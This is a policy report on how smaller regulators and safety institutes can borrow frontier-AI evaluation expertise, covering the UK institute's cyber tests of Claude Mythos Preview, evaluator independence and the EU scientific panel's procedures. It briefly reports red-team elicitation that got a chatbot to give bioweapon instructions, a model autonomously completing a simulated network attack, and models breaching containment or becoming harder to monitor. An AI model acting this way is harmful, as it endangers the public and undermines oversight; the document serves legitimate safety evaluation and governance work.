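# Sharing AI evaluation expertise among smaller regulators and safety institutes

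## What testing a frontier model takes and how a small body can borrow it

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Governments are most concerned with tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers test their own models before release, and since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test them too. Most of these are called AI safety institutes, though some use "security" instead of "safety". A 2026 New York Times profile of the British institute lists counterparts in the United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore.

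Most public bodies with a stake in the results of frontier model tests cannot run the tests themselves. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the EU AI Act on AI systems sold or used in its country, may have to judge a product built on a model that it has no means of testing. A new safety institute with a handful of engineers is hardly better off. These bodies can borrow expertise by calling on a pool of outside experts, testing together with peers, or twinning, in which a stronger institution helps them build their own capability. The expertise they need depends on what a test involves.

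### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation begins with a question narrow enough for a test to answer, such as whether a model with access to a poorly defended company network can take it over without human help. "Is this model dangerous?" is too broad. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), explains why evaluators should state both the risk or opportunity they are testing for and the context of use. A test that represents a typical user can give quite different results from one that represents a specialist or a criminal, so readers cannot apply the result without knowing which user the evaluators had in mind.

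The evaluators then need tasks that serve as a proxy for the question. These may be written questions with known answers, or a simulated environment in which the model acts step by step. Someone who knows the subject has to write them, such as a security specialist for hacking tasks, a biologist for questions about pathogens, or a native speaker for a test in Kiswahili. This is one reason the British institute recruits from intelligence agencies and universities as well as technology companies.

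Model access limits what even good tasks can reveal. With black-box access, the lowest level, evaluators send queries and read replies much as a customer would. If the model refuses to answer, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Grey-box access adds things that customers do not get, such as a version without safeguards, an unreleased version, or the developer's own documents about the model. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's numerical weights and the activity inside it as it runs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found black-box access insufficient for many rigorous audits. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with the hardware to run those models can examine them this way.

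Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The New York Times watched four experts at the British institute ask a chatbot for instructions for making a biological weapon. The chatbot refused. The experts then used custom software to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually complied. If they had stopped at the first refusal, they would have recorded the model as safe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

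Scoring can be trivial or very hard. If the task is to retrieve a hidden code, evaluators only have to check whether the model found it. If the task is to write an essay, either a person has to read it or evaluators use an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, and someone then has to check the judge. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a single success or failure may be luck. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the test and analyze the results statistically, and each repetition uses more compute, the processing power needed to run the test.

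The last task is handling the results. A record of how evaluators extracted weapons instructions is itself a hazard, and findings about an unreleased model may be commercially sensitive or bear on national security. The British institute (AISI) keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Evaluators have not settled how much to keep private. In a discussion that AISI summarised, participants saw a tension between being open about methods and keeping others from replicating dangerous capabilities. They also noted that evaluators have limited money, people and time, so somebody must decide which measurements to drop.

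Even after all this effort, test results are only a limited guide to how a model will behave outside the test. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), an article by the American broadcaster NPR, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said in the same article that moving from single models to systems of several interacting models adds new sources of variance.

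### The Mythos Preview test of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. Six days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, published its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Few public tests show so clearly how much work it takes to evaluate a frontier model.

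AISI used two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests only one skill, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI had also built a cyber range, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours.

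Mythos Preview made ten attempts on the range, each using up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

That comparison accounts for much of the cost. A score of 22 steps means little without the scores of other models on the same range, and AISI reports results for nine. Its run counts add up to more than a hundred attempts, with budgets totaling over five billion tokens, though the models may have used fewer. Performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised it further. A small institute that could afford only a tenth of the budget would have reported a weaker attacker from the same test on the same model.

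Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. If it succeeds in three of the ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. An evaluator needs some 80 attempts to estimate a rate of 30% to within ten percentage points either way. This imprecision matters a good deal to anyone trying to show that one model is more dangerous than another, or that a new safeguard has worked. It mattered less for the question at hand, since a single complete run proves that the model can do the task.

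Interpreting the results also takes expertise. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The run did not test the model's skill at attacking those systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model is bad at such attacks. AISI was equally careful in interpreting the model's success. Its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. The result therefore covers small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access, and AISI declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

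This test stayed useful for about a month. In AISI's May results, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance with so few attempts, and the first success on Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress. AISI's forecasts have gone out of date just as fast. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months. It then found that the newest models had substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI now plans ranges with monitoring and live defence, because undefended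 ones will soon no longer distinguish the best models from one another. It could publish within six days because it had worked on cyber tests since 2023, and it must keep building them to respond that quickly again.

### Minimum conditions for an independent test

Even a skilled tester can produce a worthless result if the developer decides what the tester may see and say. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, tried to set minimum requirements in AEF-1, a standard whose first version dates from December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce and RAND among the forum's founding members and reports that the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, endorsed key provisions of the standard.

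Adan and colleagues list four operating conditions. The evaluator needs technical access that allows at least open-ended queries and ideally includes the model's internals. It needs enough compute for iterative and exploratory testing, so that it can follow up surprising results instead of running a fixed list of tests once. It also needs enough time for a thorough assessment, and the analytic autonomy to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

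These conditions are easier to secure before a test than during one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside a developer's company, recommends agreeing on access rights in advance, since a developer might otherwise restrict access once a review starts to find something embarrassing. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can foresee every form of access an evaluator will need.

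AEF-1 also has rules on conflicts of interest, but they are weaker. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes its checklist question on employment, which covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals commonly look back several years; *PNAS* uses 48 months. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic of the forum, but his reading of the clause is sound. A weak disclosure rule does not show that any particular finding was wrong, but it matters to any authority that hires outside experts, because many of the people who know frontier models well have worked for the companies that make them. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets firmer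 terms for evaluators inside companies: no ownership or governance by a frontier developer, no other significant business with one, and no payment that depends on the findings.

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. This problem is harder to fix by redrafting, and it applies to a public institute that cannot compel access as much as to a private firm. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access for someone to assess the quality of the test. A small body with no model access, no compute budget and no one to write the tasks therefore cannot yet use the checklist.

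### Who has the capacity

According to The New York Times, AISI has roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure appears to cover several years and the American one only a single year, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large even so. Even AISI struggles to recruit. Its pay below the senior leadership is capped at £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. AISI also does not learn how developers train their models.

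Comparable staff and budget figures for smaller bodies are hard to find, so we have to rely on cruder measures. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Public documents are a poor guide to what a laboratory can do, though they probably overstate countries' abilities more often than they understate them. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources.

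Legal texts show a similar pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation and related duties. Ninety provide for self-assessment by the company, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and are counted in both groups. Independent review tends to come from older fields such as banking supervision and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, requires licensed financial institutions to have outside specialists review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. So an official who needs evaluation expertise may well work at a financial regulator that has never employed an AI engineer.

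### Regulators and institutes need different things

A safety institute usually advises. AISI has no regulatory power, and it can publish a finding while admitting that it does not know how the model would perform against a well-defended network. A regulator with the same uncertainty still has to decide whether to act. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and impose sanctions. A company facing a sanction is likely to contest it, and the regulator must then show why it chose the test, how it ran it, and whether someone else would get the same result.

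A safety institute can learn a lot from a rough exploratory test that a colleague abroad ran last week, but a regulator needs a record that lawyers can examine in detail. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), which discusses the AI Office's mandate to evaluate models under Article 92 of the AI Act, proposed common standards for reproducibility and for validity inside and outside the test setting. It also proposed a body to vet third-party evaluators and periodically review their fitness. The regulator's own officials have to understand a test well enough to defend it, even if someone else ran it.

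### What each form of sharing leaves behind

An expert pool is a standing list of vetted specialists whom an authority can call on for a defined task. The specialists report whether a model can do a particular thing and how confident they are in that finding. This may be enough for an authority with one urgent case, but it still needs someone on its own staff who can frame the question and recognise a bad answer. It also has to call on the pool again when the next model comes out.

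A peer network is a group of institutions that exchange methods, results or work while each keeps its own mandate. Its most ambitious product is the joint test, a single evaluation in which members divide the design, running, translation and analysis among themselves. A network gives its members a shared method. For instance, AISI (2026) reports that the international network of institutes it belongs to has completed a first best-practice document for third-party evaluators. What a member can do with the method depends on the part it played, because translating prompts teaches different things from running models.

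Twinning is an agreed partnership in which a stronger institution helps another build a named capability by a set date. The OECD essay suggested staff secondments and shared technical tools for countries that lack the means to evaluate advanced systems. Twinning usually includes both, but a secondment with no target can train one person well and leave the institution unchanged, so the definition includes a named capability and a date. Twinning is slow and ties up the stronger partner's scarce staff. It is also harder in AI because tests can quickly become less useful, as The Last Ones did. An institution that has learned to run one test will soon need another, so the capability worth having is building and revising tests.

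Real arrangements mix these forms, and their names are a poor guide. A "network" may work as a mailing list, and a "partnership" may consist of one institution's engineers doing the work for another. Adan and colleagues offer a better way to tell them apart, by separating two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what is tested, what counts as harm and how answers are scored. A partner can contribute tasks or languages to a test and still have no say over those rules. Infrastructure authority is control of the compute, data, funding and model access that the test runs on. From this distinction come four questions to put to any case of shared evaluation:

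1. Who chose the tests, including the rules for scoring them?
2. Who ran them?
3. Who had access to the model, at what level, and who could withdraw it?
4. What could the smaller body do alone afterwards?

AISI chose and ran the tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic gave it access voluntarily, since no law required it to. No smaller body took part. AISI kept the ranges, the comparison scores and the staff who had built them, and a month later it tested the next version.

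## The European Union's scientific panel as a pool of experts on call

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office. National market surveillance authorities can also ask these experts for help with their own cases. The Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (1 June 2026) introduced the first 60 members and listed cross-border market surveillance among their subjects.

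### Who supervises what

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and serve as a component in many products. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and may run on a model that another company trained. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, calls the resulting arrangement hybrid, since the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models while member states enforce most of the rules on systems.

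In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved part of that boundary. The division is now as follows:

| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office, for the Commission |
| Systems from the company, or group of companies, that also developed the underlying general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions |
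| Systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| All other systems | National authorities |

The exceptions leave several sensitive fields with national authorities even when one company made both the model and the system. They cover products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, as well as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also cover certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. A business that only uses someone else's system also answers to its national authority.

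Responsibility for an AI system therefore depends on who owns it and what it is used for, so both the AI Office and national regulators can face technically difficult cases. The AI Office is responsible for OpenAI's own chatbot. If a small company in Riga builds a recruitment program on the same OpenAI model, Latvia is responsible for that program.

A national authority that suspects a breach in a system supervised by the AI Office can refer the case to the Office under the new Article 75(2a). It sends a request with well-founded reasons for its suspicion through its country's single point of contact, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The authority does not have to run the investigation. If the system is under national supervision, the authority keeps the case and has to find the expertise to investigate it.

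### Why national authorities may need help

National authorities have strong legal powers. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. But data sets and source code are of little use to an authority if nobody on its staff can interpret them. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS doubts that most authorities could make sense of the source code.

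CMS based its figure of 2,000 on the Commission's initial list of notified authorities. The number is high because AI can be used in almost any regulated product, so it includes the inspectors of lifts, toys and fertilisers. The firm's examples include Greece's recycling agency, a regional economic inspectorate in Madeira and the occupational safety division of a state agency in northern Finland. Many of these bodies will rarely encounter an AI system, and fewer still will encounter one built on a frontier model.

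Many member states have been slow to name the bodies that should coordinate their national authorities. They had to name their authorities and single points of contact by 2 August 2025. Marcelin reports that seven months later the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states, and in April 2026 three of the eight names were still provisional. CMS, by contrast, writes that all the states met their duty to notify the Commission of their authorities. Both accounts may be right, since a government can send the Commission a long list of existing product inspectors before it decides which body will be its contact point. The AI Board is the committee in which member states' representatives coordinate, and the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) shows that states were still reporting on appointments in November 2026.

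The Commission's list names contact points but does not give their staff numbers, so readers cannot tell from it how many could run a test themselves. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office, and its preamble mentions permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. According to the same preamble, delays in setting up national authorities have contributed to the difficulty in applying the Act.

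These authorities will need skill in elicitation to enforce one of the new prohibitions. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban plainly covers an app built for this purpose. It also covers a general image editor if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble ties adequacy to the state of the art. To prove a breach, an authority must therefore show that the editor produces the images repeatedly, how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, and how they compare with the best available. This testing takes repeated runs for the same reason that AISI's cyber tests did.

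Much of the national workload is still to come. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The sixty experts

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules. The panel may have no more than 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each member state, provided that qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. The same rule applies to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries.

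Before the appointments, Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, objected to the national quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He doubted that every small state had an expert prepared for the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to choose leading researchers and independent evaluators who had tested such models, whichever country they came from.

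All 27 member states have at least one national on the final list, and 14 have exactly one. Eleven members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, come from outside the EU and the EEA, and the rules allowed at most twelve. The high number of outside members fits Zenner's view that the scarce skills are unevenly spread, though the members' nationalities don't show whether the quotas kept better candidates out.

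How useful the panel is to a regulator also depends on its members' specialisms. The European Commission's web page on the panel mentions capability evaluation, cyber offence, the security of model providers, and the measurement of computing power. These subjects suit the AI Office. An inspector of AI-controlled lifts may find fewer relevant experts, even though the selection criteria also allowed for expertise in particular sectors and in fundamental rights.

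### From a request to a team

Suppose that Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre, the country's single point of contact, receives complaints from users that an image editor will undress people in photographs. A local company built the editor on another firm's model. The Centre has nobody who can test the safeguards, so it turns to the panel.

Article 14 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires the Centre to state the purpose of the help it wants, which must relate to market surveillance under the AI Act. A request for help with the editor would qualify, but a general request to learn about image models probably would not. The Centre must also explain why the help is necessary and proportionate. It might argue that it cannot judge the safeguards without specialists and that the number of complaints justifies their time.

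The AI Office then assesses for itself whether the request is necessary and proportionate. It must consider how much capacity the panel has free and whether experts remain accessible to all member states. A well-argued request may therefore fail because too many experts are busy, or because the requesting country has recently had a large share of their time. If the AI Office refuses, it must give reasons, but Article 14 does not provide for an appeal.

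The AI Office has two weeks to process a request, but the period starts only when the request is complete. The AI Office can ask for more information at any point before its decision, and the request then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. If the AI Office asks the Centre on day 13 for technical details of the editor, and the Centre needs a month to get them from the company, the two weeks start after that month. Article 14 sets no limit on how often the AI Office can ask, so an authority that struggles to describe a technical problem is likely to wait longest.

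Once the AI Office approves the request, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors. Before appointing them, it consults the panel's chair and the experts themselves, and considers the experts' knowledge, availability, conflicts of interest and any security concerns. The Regulation sets no deadline for their work and leaves timelines to the panel's rules of procedure.

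Article 14 does not specify who designs the test. The Centre defines the purpose and remains responsible for any decision against the company, but the three experts could choose every prompt and scoring rule. The Regulation also does not provide them with computing power or software. A test of an image editor may need little of either, but a cyber range like AISI's needs a lot of both.

Article 84 of the Act, which provides for Union AI testing support separate from the panel, may fill this gap. Under Article 69(3), in the amended text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must coordinate this support efficiently with the experts' work and give member states timely access to the experts. In the Latvian case, the experts could decide what to test and interpret the results while a testing facility ran the trials. The Commission's web page on the panel mentions no such facility, and without one the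 experts would have to find their own equipment or only give advice.

### Fees, conflicts of interest and secrecy

The Centre may have to pay for the experts. The European Parliament and Council simplified the fees in the Omnibus, so a member state may now be required to pay the same rate as the Commission pays for similar work. This means a small authority does not have to negotiate with each expert, but small countries get no discount. The Implementing Regulation does not state the rate and refers to the Commission's existing provisions on pay.

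Under those rules, the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests. It reimburses travel for the panel's activities more generally. Members may also start work on their own initiative, such as a warning about a dangerous model, but Article 9 provides no fee for that work.

The conflict-of-interest rules bar members, throughout their term of office, from being employees of a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or having a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The wording leaves some doubt about whether a contract that poses no such risk is allowed. Like AEF-1, the rules do not cover past employment.

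The disclosure rules are stricter. Members must declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and update the declaration when something changes. The secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run together, must publish these declarations along with the members' CVs. The Commission reconsiders conflicts for each task, so a member with a past connection to one developer can stay on the panel and keep out of cases involving that company.

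These rules aim to keep experts independent of companies but contain no equivalent bar on working for the AI Office. In July 2026 the AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford University as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Abate was on the panel's membership list in November. His dual role may improve cooperation, but a member state that disagreed with the AI Office might prefer a rapporteur who did not also advise the Office.

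Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive information. The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations unless publication would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or strategic interests of the Union. A published opinion on the Latvian editor could help an authority in Portugal with a similar product, at least if the secretariat could include the method without teaching people how to defeat the safeguards.

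### How the panel gets information from a developer

The experts may need documents about the underlying model to judge a system, but they have no power to demand them. Under Article 15 of the Implementing Regulation, the rapporteur can ask for a formal request to be sent to the model's developer only if at least one third of the panel's members agree. On a panel of 60, that means 20 people, most of whom will have no part in the case.

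The rapporteur must also show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete application to assess it, taking account of trade secrets. It may refuse, giving reasons. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the developer.

The AI Office makes a second check when the documents arrive. The rapporteur must promise to use them only for the stated purpose and must describe how the team will keep them safe. The office can still withhold them if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. Otherwise, the rapporteur and the two contributors get access for a limited time.

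These precautions are understandable, since the documents may contain a developer's most valuable secrets or details that would help an attacker. But because Article 17 restricts access to the three experts, a national authority such as the Latvian Centre might receive advice based on documents its own lawyers had not seen. If the company challenged the findings in court, the authority would struggle to defend them unless it had obtained the documents another way.

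The procedure yields documents and information, not access to the model for testing. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that panel members may also evaluate models on the Commission's behalf under Article 92 of the Act. A national authority cannot appoint them to this role. If such an evaluation would compromise a member's independence in another panel task, the Commission must release the member from that task and find a replacement, so a national case could lose its cyber specialist.

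The panel's more forceful tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office under Article 90. It can issue one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or if a model appears to meet the conditions for "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

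A majority of all the panel's members, 31 of 60, must support an alert for it to be issued. The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert after receiving it in complete form, and may then demand information, evaluate the model, require measures from the developer or close the alert. If it takes action, the secretariat appoints another rapporteur and two contributors to advise. A national authority can bring evidence to the panel, but only the panel can issue an alert.

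### Twenty teams for twenty-seven countries

Each approved national request takes a team of three experts, so a full panel can handle at most 20 requests at once if nobody serves on two teams. That is fewer than one team for each of the 27 member states and about one for every hundred authorities that CMS counted.

If a task took three months, 20 teams working without a break would finish 80 tasks a year. At that rate, 2,000 authorities could each expect help once every 25 years. Most will never ask, so the queue would be much shorter than this suggests. The rules let one expert serve on several teams, so 20 is a practical estimate, not a legal limit.

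The supply is likely to be smaller too. Most members work in academia and have other duties. The AI Office draws on the same people, and if its projects occupied half of them, ten teams would remain for national cases. The reserve list of qualified applicants does not add to the supply, because the Commission can use it only to replace members who leave.

Specialisation further reduces the number of tasks the panel can staff at once. If nine of the 60 experts could evaluate a model's cyber capabilities, the panel could staff only three cyber tasks at a time, even if many legal scholars were free. Several national authorities are likely to ask about the same kind of product in the same month, because popular apps go on sale across the EU at once. Article 14 requires a team for each approved request and contains no procedure for merging similar ones, although the authorities could save the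 experts a good deal of time by informally agreeing to combine them.

### The panel's first six months

The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, days before the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. On 9 October it held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, in which AI models act outside the limits their developers set. Members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether models are becoming harder to monitor.

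The meeting led to practical work within weeks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to account for every time their models had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

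The Commission presents these as the AI Office's own requests, with questions from the panel, and does not mention a vote by one third of the members. This suggests a much simpler process than the one in Article 15. The AI Office already had the power to ask and needed people who knew which questions would be hard to evade. The pool of experts met that need quickly for the institution that hosts it.

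On 18 November the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, described its work to the member states on the AI Board. Five days later the panel's members met in person for the first time. They discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Commission's account of the meeting, dated 25 November, does not mention support for national authorities.

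The Commission's accounts of the panel up to that date include no qualified alerts, published opinions or requests from national authorities. The absence of opinions is fairly informative, because the secretariat must publish them without undue delay unless they are confidential. The absence of requests is less informative, because the rules do not require the AI Office to announce them. The first six months are also a poor guide to eventual demand, because most high-risk rules were still more than a year away and some countries were still appointing their authorities.

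### Central expertise and national skill

The best argument for a central pool is that specialists in frontier models are scarce. If each member state hired three, the EU would need 81 specialists, and even AISI struggles to recruit. Many of them would spend most of their time waiting for a suitable case. A shared panel lets a small country consult experts it could not employ full time.

A central panel of experts can also make enforcement more consistent. Marcelin reports that researchers worry the Act's reliance on national authorities will lead to uneven enforcement, and CMS expects some authorities to interpret the same rules differently. Experts who have assessed an image editor for Latvia are likely to apply a similar standard when Portugal asks about another. Publishing their opinions would spread that standard to authorities that never used the panel.

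But the EU's central capacity is unfinished. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. The panel's sixty advisers can spot a doubtful claim, but checking it requires equipment, model access and staff who can spend months on it.

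National authorities may learn little from advisers who come for one case and leave. The preamble to the European Commission's Implementing Regulation presents national access to the panel as a way to reinforce national capacities, but the articles provide only for help with particular tasks. They do not require the experts to train an authority's staff, work alongside them or hand over their tools.

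How much this matters depends on the authority. A recycling agency that meets one difficult AI product in five years doesn't need its own test team, because a good answer from three experts is enough. But a country's main AI authority will regularly see chatbots, image editors and recruitment programs, and their makers will update them after every investigation. If the Latvian Centre received only a report on one version of the editor, it would have to return to the panel when the company released the next one.

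The Centre could reduce that dependence by asking in its request that the experts hand over their prompts, scripts and scoring rules with their findings, and run the first trials with two Centre staff present. The AI Office would have to accept these terms as necessary and proportionate, and the Centre would have a reasonable case, because checking whether a company has fixed its product is part of market surveillance. The staff could then repeat the test on the next version, though they would still need help when a new kind of product made the old prompts useless.

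## UNESCO's expert roster and the regional AI safety networks

Most of the world's governments, including Gabon's, cannot call on the EU's panel of experts and do not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. UNESCO offers them advisers and a network of regulators. The governments of Southeast Asia have agreed to set up a regional AI safety network, and a group of researchers has proposed an institute for Africa. As of late November 2026, only the UNESCO schemes were clearly operating.

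| Arrangement | Stage by late November 2026 | What it offers or would offer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics Experts Without Borders (UNESCO) | At work since 2024 | Policy advisers on request |
| Supervising AI by Competent Authorities (UNESCO and a Dutch regulator) | Began in 2023 | Research and training for regulators |
| Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (UNESCO) | At work since 2025 | Exchange between regulators |
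| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Declared in 2025, formal establishment promised for 2026 | Training, research and common practices |
| Malaysian AI Safety Institute | Announced in 2026 | Safety assessments and testing |
| African AI Safety Institute | Proposed by researchers in 2025 | A safety centre for the continent |
| International institution for frontier AI | Suggested by more than 30 governments in 2026 | Standards, verification and a forum for governments |

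### Advisers and regulators' networks at UNESCO

UNESCO's work on AI is based on its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states approved in 2021. The Recommendation is not legally binding (The Next Web, 2023). Member states can seek help putting it into practice through AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a roster UNESCO launched in February 2024.

*United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, a catalogue from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes the people on the roster as consultants, academics, civil servants and private-sector experts with experience in designing or carrying out AI policy. Someone skilled at breaking a model's safeguards would qualify only if they had also worked on policy. The experts come from more than 50 countries, according to *Thomas Hervé Mboa Nkoudou*, a University of Ottawa notice about one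 of them. His subjects are responsible AI, digital sovereignty and inclusive innovation, so he could be more useful to a ministry writing its first AI strategy than to one that needs to know how a chatbot will behave under attack.

The European Commission pays for at least part of this. Digital Watch's *UNESCO and EU are partnering to accelerate the implementation of Recommendations* puts its contribution at €4 million, which also supports UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. That is about 1% of the British institute's government funding. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, said the Commission was financing experts and training for low-income countries. A poor country can therefore probably get an adviser without paying, but it is less clear what a richer one would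 pay. ITU's entry sets no length for a mission and lists no completed ones, so it is hard to judge how much help a country can expect.

The experts work mainly with two tools. They use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to examine a country's laws, institutions and skills, and UNESCO plans to publish the results on a website so that other governments can learn from them. They use the Ethics Impact Assessment to examine how a particular AI system is likely to affect people. Neither involves testing a model on a set of tasks. Suppose Gabon wants a chatbot to answer questions about welfare benefits. An impact assessment should prompt officials to ask how often the chatbot gives wrong answers in Fang, one of the country's main languages, but somebody else would have to test the chatbot to find out.

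Policy advice can still make later testing possible. A government drafting its first AI law can give its regulator the power to demand access to models, a power AISI lacks, or at least write testing rights into ministries' contracts for buying AI systems. An adviser who has seen other countries try this could help it avoid some serious mistakes.

UNESCO's second project, Supervising AI by Competent Authorities, is aimed at regulators. UNESCO launched it in October 2023 with the European Commission and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. The Commission's Technical Support Instrument, which helps EU member states carry out reforms, funded the project, according to the Dutch authority's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023). UNESCO was to gather information and report on how countries in Europe and beyond supervise AI. Countries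 outside the EU could read the results, but the funding was not meant for them.

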